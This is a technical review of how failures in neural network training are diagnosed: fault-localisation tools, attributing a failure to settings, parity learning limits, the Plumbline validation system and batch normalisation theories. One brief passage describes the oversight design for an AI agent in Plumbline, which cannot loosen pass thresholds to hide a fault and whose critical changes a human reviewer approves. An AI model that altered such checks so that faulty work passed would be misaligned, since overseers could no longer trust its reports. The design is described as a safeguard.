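For example, the fault injected into one of the news classifiers was a wrong activation function, which DeepDiagnosis and UMLAUT both identified. NeuraLint named the loss function instead and at first scored zero. The search then found that changing only the loss function also repaired the network, so both diagnoses were useful.

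When the researchers scored each answer against the repair that matched it best, DeepFD's recall rose to 0.61 and its precision to 0.41, although its precision on the individual faults averages only 0.37. Some of the improvement must come from an easier test, because a guess is more likely to match any of 69 repairs than a single one.

A repair may include changes that did nothing, because the search can keep a variant that performs no better than its predecessor. Finding 69 repairs therefore does not establish 69 separate causes. For the real faults, the equivalent repairs differed from the known one in 6.3 settings on average. Identifying which of those changes were necessary would take many more training runs. *Fault Localisation and Repair for DL Systems* (Kim, Humbatova and colleagues, 2025) describes removing unnecessary changes from repairs as unexplored for neural networks.

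### Reading the code instead of the run

Kim and colleagues also gave the 22 programs to GPT-4, a language model from 2023. The prompt contained the code and usually a description of the task and dataset, but no readings from training. Measured against the known repairs, GPT-4 had a recall of 0.84 and a precision of 0.39. When equivalent repairs were also counted, these rose to 0.91 and 0.46. GPT-4 gave about 6.5 suggestions per program, which helps recall, but its precision was also higher than that of the other tools. For these faults, GPT-4 did better with the code than the specialised tools did with training readings.

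Most of GPT-4's advantage comes from the artificial faults, all of which it found. These were single changes to standard example programs, and GPT-4 had probably seen many normal versions of them in its training data. On the nine real faults, its recall was 0.62 and its precision 0.42 against the known repairs. Always naming all five of DeepFD's faults would have given a recall of 0.81 with the same precision. This comparison is a little unfair to GPT-4, because DeepFD's developers chose those five for being common in the collection that supplied the real faults.

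The study also tested automatic repair. Random search, which tries random settings, did about as well as two advanced hyperparameter optimisers and better than AutoTrainer, a tool that detects symptoms and applies a matching remedy. With a budget of 20 times the original training time, random search achieved a median of 55% of the known repair's improvement, compared with 18% for AutoTrainer. The successful repairs from random search and the optimisers changed about 80% to 90% of the settings, so they are almost no help in identifying which setting was at fault.

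GPT-4's repairs had the same median improvement as the known repairs. But for artificial faults, the GPT models' repairs included only 18% of the kinds of change in the known repairs. A model can evidently suggest good settings for a task without finding what was wrong with the old ones.

### Recognising the program instead of the fault

Jahan and colleagues tested DEFault on 52 real programs from DeepFD's benchmark. It classified 94% of them as faulty and identified the kind of fault in 63%, compared with 90% and 52% for DeepFD. A diagnosis counted as correct if it included at least one of a program's faults. DEFault scored 97% and 92% on artificial faults, but those test runs came from the same collection of original programs as the training runs.

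*Evaluation-Strategy Gap in Fault Diagnosis of Deep Learning Programs* (Jahan, 2026) examined how much it matters whether a classifier is trained and tested on runs of the same programs, using 5,542 runs with injected faults from 38 programs. The classifiers had to choose among four kinds of fault, so guessing would give an accuracy of 0.25. Classifiers using the features of DeepFD and DEFault scored above 0.65 when their training data included other runs of the same programs, and 0.32 on programs they had never seen.

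The classifiers seem to recognise the program more than the fault. Using readings from the first five epochs, a simple classifier identified which of the 38 programs a run came from 62% of the time, compared with about 3% by chance. Jahan then shuffled the fault labels within each program, which removed their link to individual runs but kept each program's mix of faults. A classifier that recognises the program can still guess well from that mix, and accuracy on a version of the task with six kinds of fault fell only from 0.47 to 0.41. One of the most influential features in DEFault was graphics memory use, which could easily identify a program.

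*Deep4ge* (Jahan, 2026) reports a similar result from a larger study, which used 14,227 runs from 59 programs and tested classifiers only on programs absent from the training data. The best classifier detected faulty runs with an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 0.825, compared with 0.818 for calling every run faulty. When identifying the kind of fault, it scored highest on wrong starting weights (0.70), with 0.08 on optimiser faults and zero on activation faults. These were untuned baselines, so a better classifier might get better results from the same readings.

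Rules with fixed thresholds can't memorise programs, but they raised alarms whatever the fault. In the study of 38 programs, at least one of DeepDiagnosis's symptoms appeared in every run, so an alarm alone couldn't help an engineer choose between settings.

Curvature was more useful on new programs. Jahan used readings from the first epoch to predict which runs would reach a loss above one million. On unseen programs, adding curvature raised the chance that an unstable run would get a higher risk score than a stable one, from 0.918 to 0.977, though the uncertainty ranges overlapped. This fits the link between curvature and step size, but curvature predicts a symptom and doesn't identify which setting to change. It doesn't identify a layer either, because curvature in the unstable runs was high throughout the network.

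All these results come from fairly small feedforward, convolutional and recurrent networks. They say little about diagnosing a loss spike in a large transformer.

### When no single setting is at fault

Computing recall and precision requires a definite list of the faulty settings in a failed run. Two simple cases show why such a list may not exist.

In the first case, a run fails because it combines a high learning rate with no warmup. Either a lower learning rate or a warmup would repair it. In the second case, every weight in a ReLU network starts at zero, so almost no gradient reaches the hidden layers, and the learning rate is also high enough to make any normally initialised version diverge. Either fault is enough to ruin the run, so the engineer has to repair both. With A and B for the two repairs, 1 for a run that trains and 0 for one that fails, the results are:

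| Repairs made | High learning rate, no warmup | Zero weights, high learning rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| A only | 1 | 0 |
| B only | 1 | 0 |
| A and B | 1 | 1 |

An engineer who changes one setting at a time can be misled when two settings are at fault. If the run fails only when both faults are present, repairing either one fixes it, so one engineer blames the learning rate and another blames the missing warmup. If each fault is enough to make the run fail, neither repair works alone, and the engineer may wrongly clear both settings. Philosophers call this overdetermination. The run would still have failed without either one of the faults, so neither is a counterfactual cause by itself, but the two together are.

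Shapley values, which come from game theory, are a standard way to divide credit for a joint result. Each repair gets the average of what it adds when it comes first and what it adds when it comes second. Writing v for the results in the table:

```
credit for A = ½ [v(A) − v(none)] + ½ [v(A and B) − v(B)]

learning rate and warmup:        ½ (1 − 0) + ½ (1 − 1) = ½
zero weights and learning rate:  ½ (0 − 0) + ½ (1 − 0) = ½
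```

By symmetry, B also gets one half in both cases. The scores are identical even though one run needs a single repair and the other needs two. The difference appears only in the interaction term, which compares the effect of both repairs together with the sum of their separate effects:

```
interaction = v(A and B) − v(A) − v(B) + v(none)

learning rate and warmup:        1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1
zero weights and learning rate:  1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = +1
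```

A negative interaction means one repair can replace the other, and a positive one means they work only together. The signs reverse if an engineer starts with a working run and measures how adding faults makes it fail.

The news classifier resembles the first case, since changing either the activation function or the loss function fixed it. The digit network from Stack Overflow fits less clearly, because a low enough learning rate would have stopped its numbers from overflowing, but the network would still have needed activation functions to do more than a single layer could.

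With two settings, telling the cases apart takes four runs, or more if the outcome varies with the random seed. The digit network had 12 hyperparameters, so testing every combination would take 4,096 runs even with only one alternative value for each.

### Importance across many runs

Teams that tune hyperparameters often have results from hundreds of runs already, and can use them to estimate which settings matter. Hutter, Hoos and Leyton-Brown (2014), in *An Efficient Approach for Assessing Hyperparameter Importance*, do this with functional ANOVA, a way to divide the variation in performance among settings and their combinations. They first fit a model that predicts performance from the settings, then split its predictions f into parts:

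```
f(x) = f₀ + Σᵢ fᵢ(xᵢ) + Σᵢⱼ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ) + …
importance of setting i = variance of fᵢ / variance of f
```

Here f₀ is the average performance over the whole range of settings. fᵢ is how far that average moves when setting i is fixed at a particular value and the others vary. fᵢⱼ is the extra effect of a particular pair of values for settings i and j, after subtracting their separate effects.

Importance scores alone can't distinguish the two cases above. In both, if the four combinations are equally common, each setting accounts for a third of the variance and their interaction for the remaining third. Variance is never negative, so the scores lose the sign that distinguishes the cases. An engineer would have to look at the values of fᵢⱼ to see whether either repair is enough on its own or both are needed.

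The scores also depend on which settings the team tried. Suppose runs fail only when they combine a high learning rate with no warmup, and half of all runs use warmup. The importance of each setting then changes with the proportion of runs that have a high learning rate:

| Runs with a high learning rate | Learning rate | Warmup | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 47% | 5% | 47% |
| 50% | 33% | 33% | 33% |
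| 90% | 9% | 82% | 9% |

A failed run with a high learning rate and no warmup is the same in every row, and so is the reason it failed. Only the range of other runs changes. A team can use functional ANOVA to decide which settings to focus on when tuning similar networks over that range, but not to explain why a particular run failed.

*HyperSHAP* (2025) uses Shapley values and interactions for the same purpose, preserving the sign of each interaction. One of its analyses measures how much a team could gain by tuning each setting within a range, so it has the same limitation when used for diagnosis. Another compares a single configuration with a reference configuration, much like the two cases above.

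The second analysis comes closer to explaining a single failure, but its result can depend on the choice of reference run. It attributes the failure entirely to the missing warmup if the reference has the same high learning rate and uses warmup, but entirely to the learning rate if the reference has a low learning rate and no warmup. An earlier run that worked, if the team has one, is usually the most useful reference because its differences from the failed run include everything the team could undo to get back to a working configuration.

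## Failures that gradients do not show

Gradient norms can look normal even when a run fails. In some failed runs, the layers and hyperparameters are fine and the program computes the gradient correctly, but the gradient contains almost no information about what the network should learn. In others, the program prepares the wrong labels, loads the wrong weights or averages the loss incorrectly, and the loss falls anyway.

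### Learning parity

In *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah (2017) trained networks to learn the parity of a secret subset of bits, which is whether the subset contains an even or odd number of ones. They picked a random subset of the d bit positions, then labelled random d-bit strings +1 if the bits in those positions had an even number of ones and −1 if odd. For example, if the subset is positions 1 and 3, the string 101 gets +1 and 100 gets −1.

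A network can't learn this task by finding the right bits one at a time. Flipping any bit in the subset flips the label, so a predictor that uses all but one of the right bits is correct only half the time.

The network had one hidden layer of 10d ReLU units, and 3d/2 would have been enough to compute any parity. But accuracy after a fixed number of steps fell as d grew, and at around 30 bits the network did no better than guessing.

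### How little the gradient depends on the target

To explain the failure, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues asked how much the gradient would change if the secret subset were different. Let H be the collection of possible targets, and let F_h(w) be the average loss over all inputs when the target is h and the weights are w. They proved that:

```
average over h of ‖∇F_h(w) − mean gradient‖²  ≤  G(w)² / |H|
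```

|H| is the number of possible targets. G² is an upper limit on the mean squared length of g, the derivative of the network's output with respect to its weights. The theorem has three premises:

- The possible targets are uncorrelated, so the product of any two averages zero over the inputs, and the mean square of each is at most 1.
- The network's output is differentiable, and G is finite.
- The loss is either the squared error or a function of the prediction times a label of ±1, with a slope no steeper than 1.

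Parities meet the first premise when the input bits are random and independent. For any two different subsets, at least one bit is in one subset but not the other, and that bit makes the product of their labels positive half the time and negative the other half.

The proof is short for the squared error. With p for the network's output and E for the average over inputs, the gradient has two parts:

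```
∇F_h = E[p g] − E[h g]
```

The first part is the same for every target. The second measures how strongly the target correlates with each entry of g. Uncorrelated targets behave like perpendicular directions, and a vector's squared coordinates along perpendicular directions add up to at most its squared length. The squared correlations with all the targets therefore add up to at most G², so their average over the targets is at most G²/|H|.

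With 30 bits there are 2³⁰ possible subsets, so the variance is at most about one billionth of G². Variance is a squared length, so the part of the gradient that depends on the target typically has a length of at most G/32,768. A minibatch of 1,000 examples can add noise of roughly G/32, about a thousand times as much. Reducing the noise to the size of the signal would take a minibatch of around a billion examples, as many as there are possible inputs. With 60 bits, the signal would be about a billionth of G and could disappear in FP32 rounding.

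The bound holds for any differentiable architecture and at any fixed weights. Adding layers may change G, but not the number of possible targets.

This is strong evidence that ordinary training will fail, but it does not prove it. *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning* (2020) points out that an algorithm could reconstruct the parity from the gradients on a list of random inputs. Each labelled example contains some information about the subset, and most of it disappears only when training averages the examples. Kim and Suzuki (2024), in *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought*, note that Gaussian elimination, a standard method for solving simultaneous equations, needs only a number of examples proportional to d.

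Proofs that gradient methods must fail also assume that each gradient contains a tiny error. Kim and Suzuki observe that one such proof works only if an adversary chooses the errors, which is not the case for ordinary rounding errors.

### Making parity learnable

Networks can learn parity if one of the theorem's conditions changes. The easiest to see is the distribution of the inputs. Write each bit as +1 or −1, so that the label is the product of the bits in the subset, and suppose each bit is +1 in 90% of examples instead of half. Its mean is then 0.8. For a subset of three bits, the covariance between the label and a single bit is:

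```
bit in the subset:      0.8² − 0.8⁴ = 0.23
bit outside the subset: 0.8⁴ − 0.8⁴ = 0
```

Each relevant bit now gives its own signal. Even with 15 bits in the subset, the covariance is about 0.016, compared with zero for evenly distributed bits.

*Learning Parities with Neural Networks* (2020) proves a result of this kind for a distribution that is only partly uniform. For some units, the gradient at the first step of training is large for the weights of the relevant bits and negligible for the weights of the other bits. *Provable Guarantees for Neural Networks via Gradient Feature Learning* (2023) cites several studies in which networks learned parities from structured inputs with small errors, while methods that can't learn new features did worse.

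A second remedy is to supply intermediate labels. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues built a visual version of the task in which each example consists of k small images of a line sloping up or down, and the final label is the parity of the k slopes. One network turns each image into a score, and another combines the scores. With only the final label, the system learned when k was 1 or 2 but failed completely at 3, even after 20,000 steps. When it also received the slope of each line, it learned quickly, in runs of 2,500 steps.

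To see why, they measured the ratio of the useful signal in the gradient to its variation between examples, at the start of training and in the last layer of the network that scores the images. With three or more images and only the final label, this ratio was extremely small. An engineer who saw this might suspect that layer, but extra labels were enough to fix the training.

Kim and Suzuki proved that intermediate labels can help a transformer in a similar way. For example, they broke the parity of eight bits into seven products of two numbers each, and gave the model the correct result of every earlier product. With 16 input bits, there are at most 231 possible pairs at each stage, compared with 12,870 subsets of eight bits. The model can learn the parity in a single gradient step. Their simplified transformer had one layer and a fixed feed-forward function chosen to multiply two bits,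 so a standard transformer may need much more training.

Changing only the architecture doesn't avoid the bound when the subset is random, but it can help if the engineer already knows something about the target. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues note that an LSTM, a recurrent network with a memory cell, can learn the parity of all d bits. Only one such function exists, so |H| is 1 and the theorem rules out very little. Leaving out one of 30 bits gives 30 possible targets, so the bound still allows a usable signal but doesn't guarantee one. *Learning High-Degree Parities* (2024) finds that whether networks learn full or almost full parities depends on their starting weights.

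Architecture can matter more when the gradient does depend on the target but points in a poor direction. In another experiment, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues trained networks to find the bends in a jagged line from the heights of n = 100 points. For a fully connected layer, the number of training steps needed grows at least as fast as n^3.5. A convolutional layer, which has only three weights to learn here, reduces this to about n³. Rescaling that layer's inputs makes the number of steps independent of n. A deeper network did not solve the problem.

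### Why no layer is at fault

In the 30-bit parity experiment, no layer is faulty. Every layer receives a correct gradient, and the bound would still hold if an engineer replaced, widened or froze any of them. Biased inputs or intermediate labels could have prevented the failure, but those are changes to the task and the data rather than to a layer.

Layer-level methods still produce a ranking for such a run, because some layer always has the largest gradient norm or the most harmful share of the loss change. A better check is to hold the weights fixed and compare the gradient for the true labels with the gradient for randomly shuffled ones. *Learning High-Degree Parities* similarly uses the gradient of a random classification task to define a measure called gradient alignment. If the true-label and shuffled-label gradients differ by no more than minibatch noise, the engineer should examine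 the task and the labels before any layer. The comparison can't distinguish an uninformative task from a dataset whose labels were already scrambled.

### Faults that leave the loss falling

Silent faults are a different problem, because the network does learn, but from the wrong data or the wrong starting point. Plumbline, the validation system that Wen and colleagues built at Amazon, looks for them before a long run starts. In September and October 2026, the team applied it to five newly released language models and three training frameworks, the software that runs large training jobs. They found 61 problems, 32 of them silent, and grouped them into seven patterns:

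| Pattern | Problems | Silent | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens or loss masks differ from the official release | 12 | 11 | GLM-5.3-Flash received no training on the token that ends a reply |
| Layers break when split across processors, or with other settings | 14 | 6 | Some weights in DeepSeek-V4-Flash received eight times their gradient |
| Failures depend on sequence length | 9 | 1 | Qwen3.8-Flash-Next ran out of memory on long documents |
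| Optimiser updates are lost or misapplied | 7 | 4 | 92% of sampled weights that should have changed did not |
| A resumed run differs from its checkpoint | 5 | 5 | The optimiser lost count of its steps |
| Converting a checkpoint alters it | 10 | 5 | Loading gpt-oss-20b transposed some of its matrices |
| Jobs on several machines hang or fail to start | 4 | 0 | One exchange of data between processors never finished |

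The team counted a root cause once for each framework where it appeared, so the 61 problems include some repeats. Nobody knows how many faults Plumbline missed.

A loss mask selects the tokens that count towards the loss. If it leaves out the token that ends a reply, the model gets no training in when to stop. The loss can't show this, because it is computed without that token.

The transposed matrices in gpt-oss-20b were square, so their dimensions were still correct. The run began with a loss of 17.08 instead of 1.48. Guessing evenly among 200,000 tokens would give a loss of about 12.2, so the model started much worse than chance. The loss then fell, and the run passed a test that checked whether training was stable but not whether the loss was correct. An engineer who knew the correct starting loss could have found the fault at the first step.

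The lost updates came from storing the weights in BF16, which rounds away very small changes. With Adam and a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁶, a typical step is too small to change any weight larger than about 0.002. The gradients may be normal, but an engineer could detect the fault by measuring how far the stored weights move.

Wrong loss normalisation can also go unnoticed. Suppose one machine processes 100 tokens with an average loss of 3, and another processes 900 with an average of 1. The correct average is 1.2. If the program averages the two machines' results without weighting them by token count, it gets 2, and each token on the first machine counts nine times as much as each token on the second. Plumbline checks for this by recalculating the loss in FP32 from the model's logits.

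### Comparing each part with a reference

Tests that compared one part of training with a trusted reference first revealed 29 of the 32 silent problems. Reading the code first revealed two, and watching whole runs only one. At least 16 of these problems were in runs that looked stable to the end.

Some of these tests require an exact match. To check the data, Plumbline compares every token and label with those from the model's official chat template, which sets the format of a conversation. Before loading a checkpoint, it fills every weight with NaN, so any weight the program fails to load is easy to spot. To test whether the program saves the model correctly, Plumbline trains for one step with a learning rate of zero and checks that the saved weights equal the originals.

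Gradients never match exactly, because processors round numbers and add them in different orders. Plumbline therefore compares them within a tolerance. It runs one training step in the framework and one in the reference, usually the code published with the model, on the same examples. The reference runs in FP32 on an ordinary processor and handles each document separately. For each layer group, such as the attention weights or the experts (feed-forward blocks of which each token uses only a few), Plumbline calculates:

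```
s = ‖g − g_ref‖ / ‖g_ref‖
fail if s > 4 · max(F₁, F₂)
```

Here g is the framework's gradient and g_ref is the reference's. F₁ is the value of s between two identical runs of the framework, and F₂ is the value of s between BF16 and FP32 versions of the reference. If these noise levels are 0.005 and 0.01, the group fails when s exceeds 0.04.

Comparing the gradients themselves can reveal faults that barely change their norms. Suppose that the gradient for some weights has 1% of the norm of their group's gradient, and a bug makes it eight times too large. The group's gradient norm rises by only 0.3%, but s is 0.07, which is above the limit. Reversing the sign of the whole gradient leaves the norm unchanged and gives an s of 2.

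The threshold has less support than the formula. In tests of three models on three frameworks, s was at most 3.44 times the noise when the team knew of no defect, and at least 4.35 times the noise when a known defect made a group fail. The 4.35 figure covers only defects that the test detected, so it doesn't show how many stay below the threshold.

The test would also miss a bug shared by the framework and the reference, because both gradients would be wrong in the same way. Wen and colleagues cite a study of the testing tool TransFuzz in which comparing results from two kinds of processor missed 30 of 31 silent bugs. They therefore prefer a reference from outside the framework. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash had no such reference, so its layers went untested.

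The test also covers only one step and just enough of a model's first layers to include every layer type. It might miss a failure that builds up over thousands of steps. An error that comes from BF16 arithmetic itself could raise the noise level F₂ and stay below the limit. A network trained on 30-bit parity would also pass, because its gradients are correct.

### A drop in benchmark scores without a loss spike

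Even a loss that looks right may not reflect what a model can do. *K2-Horizon* reports that the K2 Team's 3.7-billion-parameter model suddenly got worse during mid-training, the stage after its main training run. After 20,000 steps, its score had fallen by about 28 percentage points on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions, and by about 15 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The loss did not spike when the scores fell. By the next evaluated checkpoint, both scores had risen above their levels before the drop.

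The K2 Team gives no cause. The published curve shows the loss only at the evaluated checkpoints, so a short spike between them would not appear.

The loss is an average over all tokens, so a real change may not be noticeable in it. If one token in 500 determines whether an answer counts as correct, and the loss on that token rises by 5, the average rises by only 0.01.

The model in training may also never have been damaged. An error in converting or testing that one checkpoint could have lowered its scores without affecting the next checkpoint. An engineer could check by converting the checkpoint again, repeating the tests and reading the model's answers. If the scores recovered, the fault would lie in the original conversion or testing. If they stayed low, the answers might show whether the model had lost knowledge or only changed how it presented its results.

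### Tracing a fault to a line of code

When a test fails, Plumbline's engineers still have to find the cause. Wen and colleagues describe one search in full. It concerns an obvious fault, a run of DeepSeek-V4-Flash that used up its memory, but the team traces silent ones in the same way. The model had trained on texts of a few hundred tokens. With texts of up to 4,914 tokens, spread over eight machines, it stopped in its first backward pass. The search went as follows:

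1. The run's records showed that every process handling the model's last layers had requested a single block of memory of hundreds of gigabytes, more than twice what was free. This suggested an operation whose memory use grows faster than the length of the text.
2. A test with long texts reproduced the error on one machine in about three minutes. Communication between machines was therefore not the cause. The error also appeared with other ways of dividing up the model.
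3. The code revealed an operation in the attention layer that collects keys and values for each token. In the backward pass, it created a gradient for a much larger table than it needed.
4. A small calculation on an ordinary processor confirmed that it did so.

For b texts of L tokens, each with n entries in the table, the operation needs this much memory:

```
bytes = (b · L) × (b · n) × 512 × 2
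```

If n is about equal to L, four texts of 4,914 tokens need about 370 gigabytes. One text needs only about 23 gigabytes, because b appears twice in the formula. After accounting for the system's rounding of memory requests, the formula matched all 16 requests in the records. Each match implied a text length, and on the single machine each of those lengths belonged to a text in the batch.

This is unusually good evidence of a mechanism because it explains the exact size of the failure as well as where it happened. The test that located the cause took about half an hour on one machine. The searches traced 50 of the 61 problems to specific places in the code.

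### How much AI agents can do

An AI agent does most of this work. It plans and runs the tests, suggests explanations, and chooses the experiment that needs the fewest resources and could rule one out. It can't change the pass thresholds, which stay fixed within each version of Plumbline, so it can't hide a fault by loosening them.

A human reviewer sets the task, approves the plan and decides on critical changes, such as a fix that would alter what a test measures. A second agent reconstructs each finding from the raw records before the reviewer confirms it. When a search produces a possible new test, the reviewer decides whether to add it to the next version. Wen and colleagues intend to automate more of these decisions.

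Coding agents also monitor training runs at OpenAI, whose *Research acceleration* (2026) measures how much these agents speed up the company's research. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that OpenAI estimated agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, compared with 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

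The 79% figure covers monitoring in general, so it doesn't measure how often agents would notice a silent fault. An agent that read only the loss curve of gpt-oss-20b would have seen the loss fall steadily. To suspect the transposed matrices, it would have needed to know that the loss should have started at 1.48.

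## What a successful fix does and does not explain

Wen and colleagues could check their account of the memory fault against the exact number of bytes that each process had requested. Most diagnoses have much less behind them. An engineer notices an abnormal reading, changes something to correct it, and sees the next run succeed. The argument then goes:

1. The run failed.
2. Some quantity X was abnormal in the failed run.
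3. A change aimed at X restored training.
4. Therefore X caused the failure.

If a change repeatably fixes training, whatever it altered was a counterfactual cause of the failure, but that may not be the suspected fault. Blaming the suspected fault also requires that the change worked by correcting it and that the rerun would have failed without the change.

### Three ways the argument goes wrong

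Most changes affect several quantities at once. In the ten-layer sigmoid chain, larger starting weights strengthened both the gradients and the forward signal, so an engineer who watched only the gradients would have attributed the fix to them alone.

The suspected cause may also be a by-product of the real one. Suppose the curvature of the loss exceeds the stability limit for the current learning rate, so the weights oscillate and the gradient norm climbs. The engineer blames the large gradients and lowers the learning rate. The oscillation stops, the gradient norm returns to normal and the run succeeds. This outcome fits the engineer's diagnosis, even though the large gradients were only a symptom. Reducing the logged gradient norm alone would not have fixed the run, but engineers can rarely change a symptom without also changing one of its causes.

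The third problem is that a run can succeed by luck. Suppose a run fails with 70% of random seeds. A useless change tested with a new seed then has a 30% chance of appearing to work. If the engineer tries five useless changes, once each, the chance that at least one appears to work is 1 − 0.7⁵, or 83%. The same useless change would appear to work three times in a row only 2.7% of the time. The K2-Horizon restart happened to get past a troublesome step, and if someone had adjusted a setting just before it, the adjustment would have appeared to fix the problem.

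### Batch normalisation and internal covariate shift

Batch normalisation is probably the best-studied case of a fix that worked before anyone could explain it. Ioffe and Szegedy used it to match the accuracy of a leading ImageNet classifier in a fourteenth of the training steps. They credited this to reducing internal covariate shift, the change in the distribution of a layer's inputs as training updates earlier layers.

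The original argument for batch normalisation treats the later layers of a network as a network of their own. A gradient step on those layers is exactly the step they would take if the earlier layers' outputs were their training data. Networks train better when the distribution of their data stays the same, so the later layers should also train better when their inputs are stable, because they no longer have to readjust whenever the earlier layers change. Stable inputs should also keep sigmoid units out of the flat regions where gradients vanish. Batch normalisation should provide this stability by fixing the inputs' mean and variance.

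But Ioffe and Szegedy themselves point out that batch normalisation also makes gradients less dependent on the scale of the weights, permits much higher learning rates and acts as a regulariser. Faster training alone can't show which effect was responsible.

Lipton and Steinhardt (2018) cited this explanation in *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship* as an example of speculation presented as fact. The original paper never specifies how to measure the change in distribution, so it is hard to tell whether the claim is true. *Understanding Batch Normalization* (2018) similarly argues that a definition this vague is hard to falsify, and that the method's success can be explained without it.

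Other researchers nevertheless repeated the explanation as established fact. For example, *Normalization Propagation* (2016) credits Ioffe and Szegedy with identifying an important problem in training deep networks, then proposes another way to solve it. Lipton and Steinhardt admit to similar lapses in their own papers. They cite the paper that introduced dropout as a better example. It speculates at length about sexual reproduction, but only in a section labelled "Motivation".

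### Putting the shift back

Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2018) tested the explanation directly in *How Does Batch Normalization Help Optimization?* They trained a VGG image network on CIFAR-10 for 15,000 steps, with and without batch normalisation. The network with normalisation trained faster and reached 83% test accuracy, against 80% for the network without it. But when they plotted the inputs to individual layers over time, the distributions were about equally stable in both networks.

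They then trained a third network and deliberately made its layers' inputs unstable. After each batch normalisation layer, they added random noise to every unit's value for every example. The noise had a non-zero mean, and its distribution changed at each step. If batch normalisation helped by stabilising the layers' inputs, the noise should have removed the benefit.

The noisy network trained almost as well as the ordinary normalised one and much better than the network without normalisation, even though its inputs were less stable than the latter's. This is strong evidence that normalisation does not help by stabilising the mean and variance, because the experiment kept the normalisation and reversed only that supposed effect.

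Unstable inputs can still be harmful. The same amount of noise stopped the unnormalised network from training at all. The difference may arise because each normalisation layer subtracts the minibatch mean, which can remove part of the shift that the noise introduced one layer earlier. Batch normalisation may therefore protect a network against large shifts, even if that isn't why it speeds up ordinary training.

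A defender of the original explanation could also say that mean and variance are the wrong way to measure the shift. Santurkar and colleagues therefore tried a definition based on gradients:

```
shift for layer i = ‖G − G′‖
G  = gradient of layer i before the earlier layers are updated
G′ = gradient of layer i after they are updated, on the same minibatch
```

In the two-weight network used earlier to explain loss change allocation, the derivative for b starts at −1.600. Applying only the first step's change to a makes it −1.605, so the shift for b is 0.005.

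By this measure, batch normalisation often increased the shift. The clearest case was a 25-layer linear network trained with full-batch gradient descent. Without normalisation, it had almost no shift throughout training. With normalisation, it trained far better, even though the gradients before and after the update were almost uncorrelated. Part of this difference in shift may come from the speed of learning, since layers whose weights barely change can't shift one another's inputs much. Even so, the result is the opposite of what the original explanation predicts.

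### The smoothness account and its critics

Santurkar and colleagues proposed instead that batch normalisation makes the loss surface smoother, so the gradient stays reliable over a longer step. They measured this by moving the weights along the gradient and recording how much the loss and the gradient changed. Early in training, the gradient changed nearly a hundred times less in the normalised network than in the unnormalised one. This could explain why normalised networks tolerate larger learning rates.

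They also proved a bound for a single normalisation layer. Let v hold the derivatives of the loss with respect to one unit's values y on the m examples in a minibatch, and let v_BN hold the same derivatives after adding batch normalisation:

```
‖v_BN‖² ≤ (γ²/σ²) · [ ‖v‖² − (1/m)(Σᵢ vᵢ)² − (1/m)(Σᵢ vᵢ ŷᵢ)² ]
```

Here σ is the standard deviation of the unit's values, ŷ is those values after normalisation, and γ is the learned scale. The two subtracted terms arise because adding a constant to all m values, or stretching them all by the same factor, does not change their normalised values, so the gradient has no component in either direction.

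How much this helps depends on γ, σ and the minibatch size m. If γ is 1 and σ is 2, the squared length of the gradient falls to a quarter or less. If σ is 0.5 instead, the factor in front is 4 and the bound allows the gradient to grow. The subtracted terms cover only two of the m directions. With 128 examples and a gradient spread evenly over all directions, they would remove less than 2% of its squared length, though Santurkar and colleagues expect real gradients to lie more along these two directions. *The Modern Mathematics of Deep Learning* (2021) says that the gradient shrinks considerably only in some cases, such as when γ is smaller than the standard deviation or the minibatch is not too large.

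Santurkar and colleagues also tested other kinds of normalisation, which centred the values as before but divided them by other measures of their size, such as the average absolute value. These methods made the distributions of layer inputs less stable than in the unnormalised network, but they smoothed the loss surface and improved training by about as much as batch normalisation did. In the deep linear network, dividing by the average absolute value worked better than batch normalisation. Across these methods, better training accompanied a smoother loss surface rather than more stable inputs.

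The argument for smoothness still has the form that made the earlier explanation unreliable, because it infers the cause from a repair that made the loss surface smoother and improved training. The normalisation methods all share other features too, and the experiments don't hold those features fixed while changing smoothness. *Exponential convergence rates for Batch Normalization* (2018) develops one rival account, in which normalisation helps by separating the length of the weights from their direction, so that training can adjust each independently. It notes that weight normalisation, which makes this separation without minibatch statistics, speeds up training in a similar way.

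The same paper argues that conclusions about the whole landscape would require knowing the curvature in every direction, including flat directions and those that curve downwards. Santurkar and colleagues looked mainly along the gradient, though they report that the loss behaves similarly along random directions. The batch-normalised model that Gao and colleagues analysed is another reason for caution, because its curvature rose during training until it became unstable.

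Batch normalisation may help residual networks through yet another mechanism. *Graphs for deep learning representations* (2020) describes a later account in which batch normalisation reduces the influence of most residual blocks early in training, so the network behaves like a much shallower one, which smooths the loss surface. Smoothness would be an intermediate step in this account, and an engineer could perhaps get the same benefit by scaling down the blocks directly. Santurkar and colleagues left residual networks out of their study because residual connections seemed to have several of the same benefits as batch normalisation, which would have made the results harder to interpret.

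It is well established that batch normalisation improves training in many networks, and fairly clear that stable layer inputs are not the reason. A smoother loss surface is a plausible explanation with good supporting evidence, but it may be one of several, and the most important one may differ between architectures.

### Several causes for one symptom

A network that loses plasticity gradually becomes worse at learning anything new. This is a particular problem in deep reinforcement learning, where a network learns from the rewards for its own actions, so the data and targets keep changing.

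Sokar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023), in *The Dormant Neuron Phenomenon in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, connected it to units that have almost stopped responding. They scored each unit by its average activity relative to the rest of its layer:

```
score of unit i = average |hᵢ| / mean of this average over the layer's units
```

A unit is dormant if its score is at or below a small threshold. The number of dormant units grew as agents learned to play Atari games. The researchers' remedy, ReDo, periodically gives these units new random incoming weights and sets their outgoing weights to zero, so that the network's output hardly changes at first. Agents with ReDo had fewer dormant units and learned better.

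This is the usual inference from a successful fix to a cause, and the fix again changes more than the problem it targets. Replacing the incoming weights also removes any other problems with the old ones, such as excessive growth.

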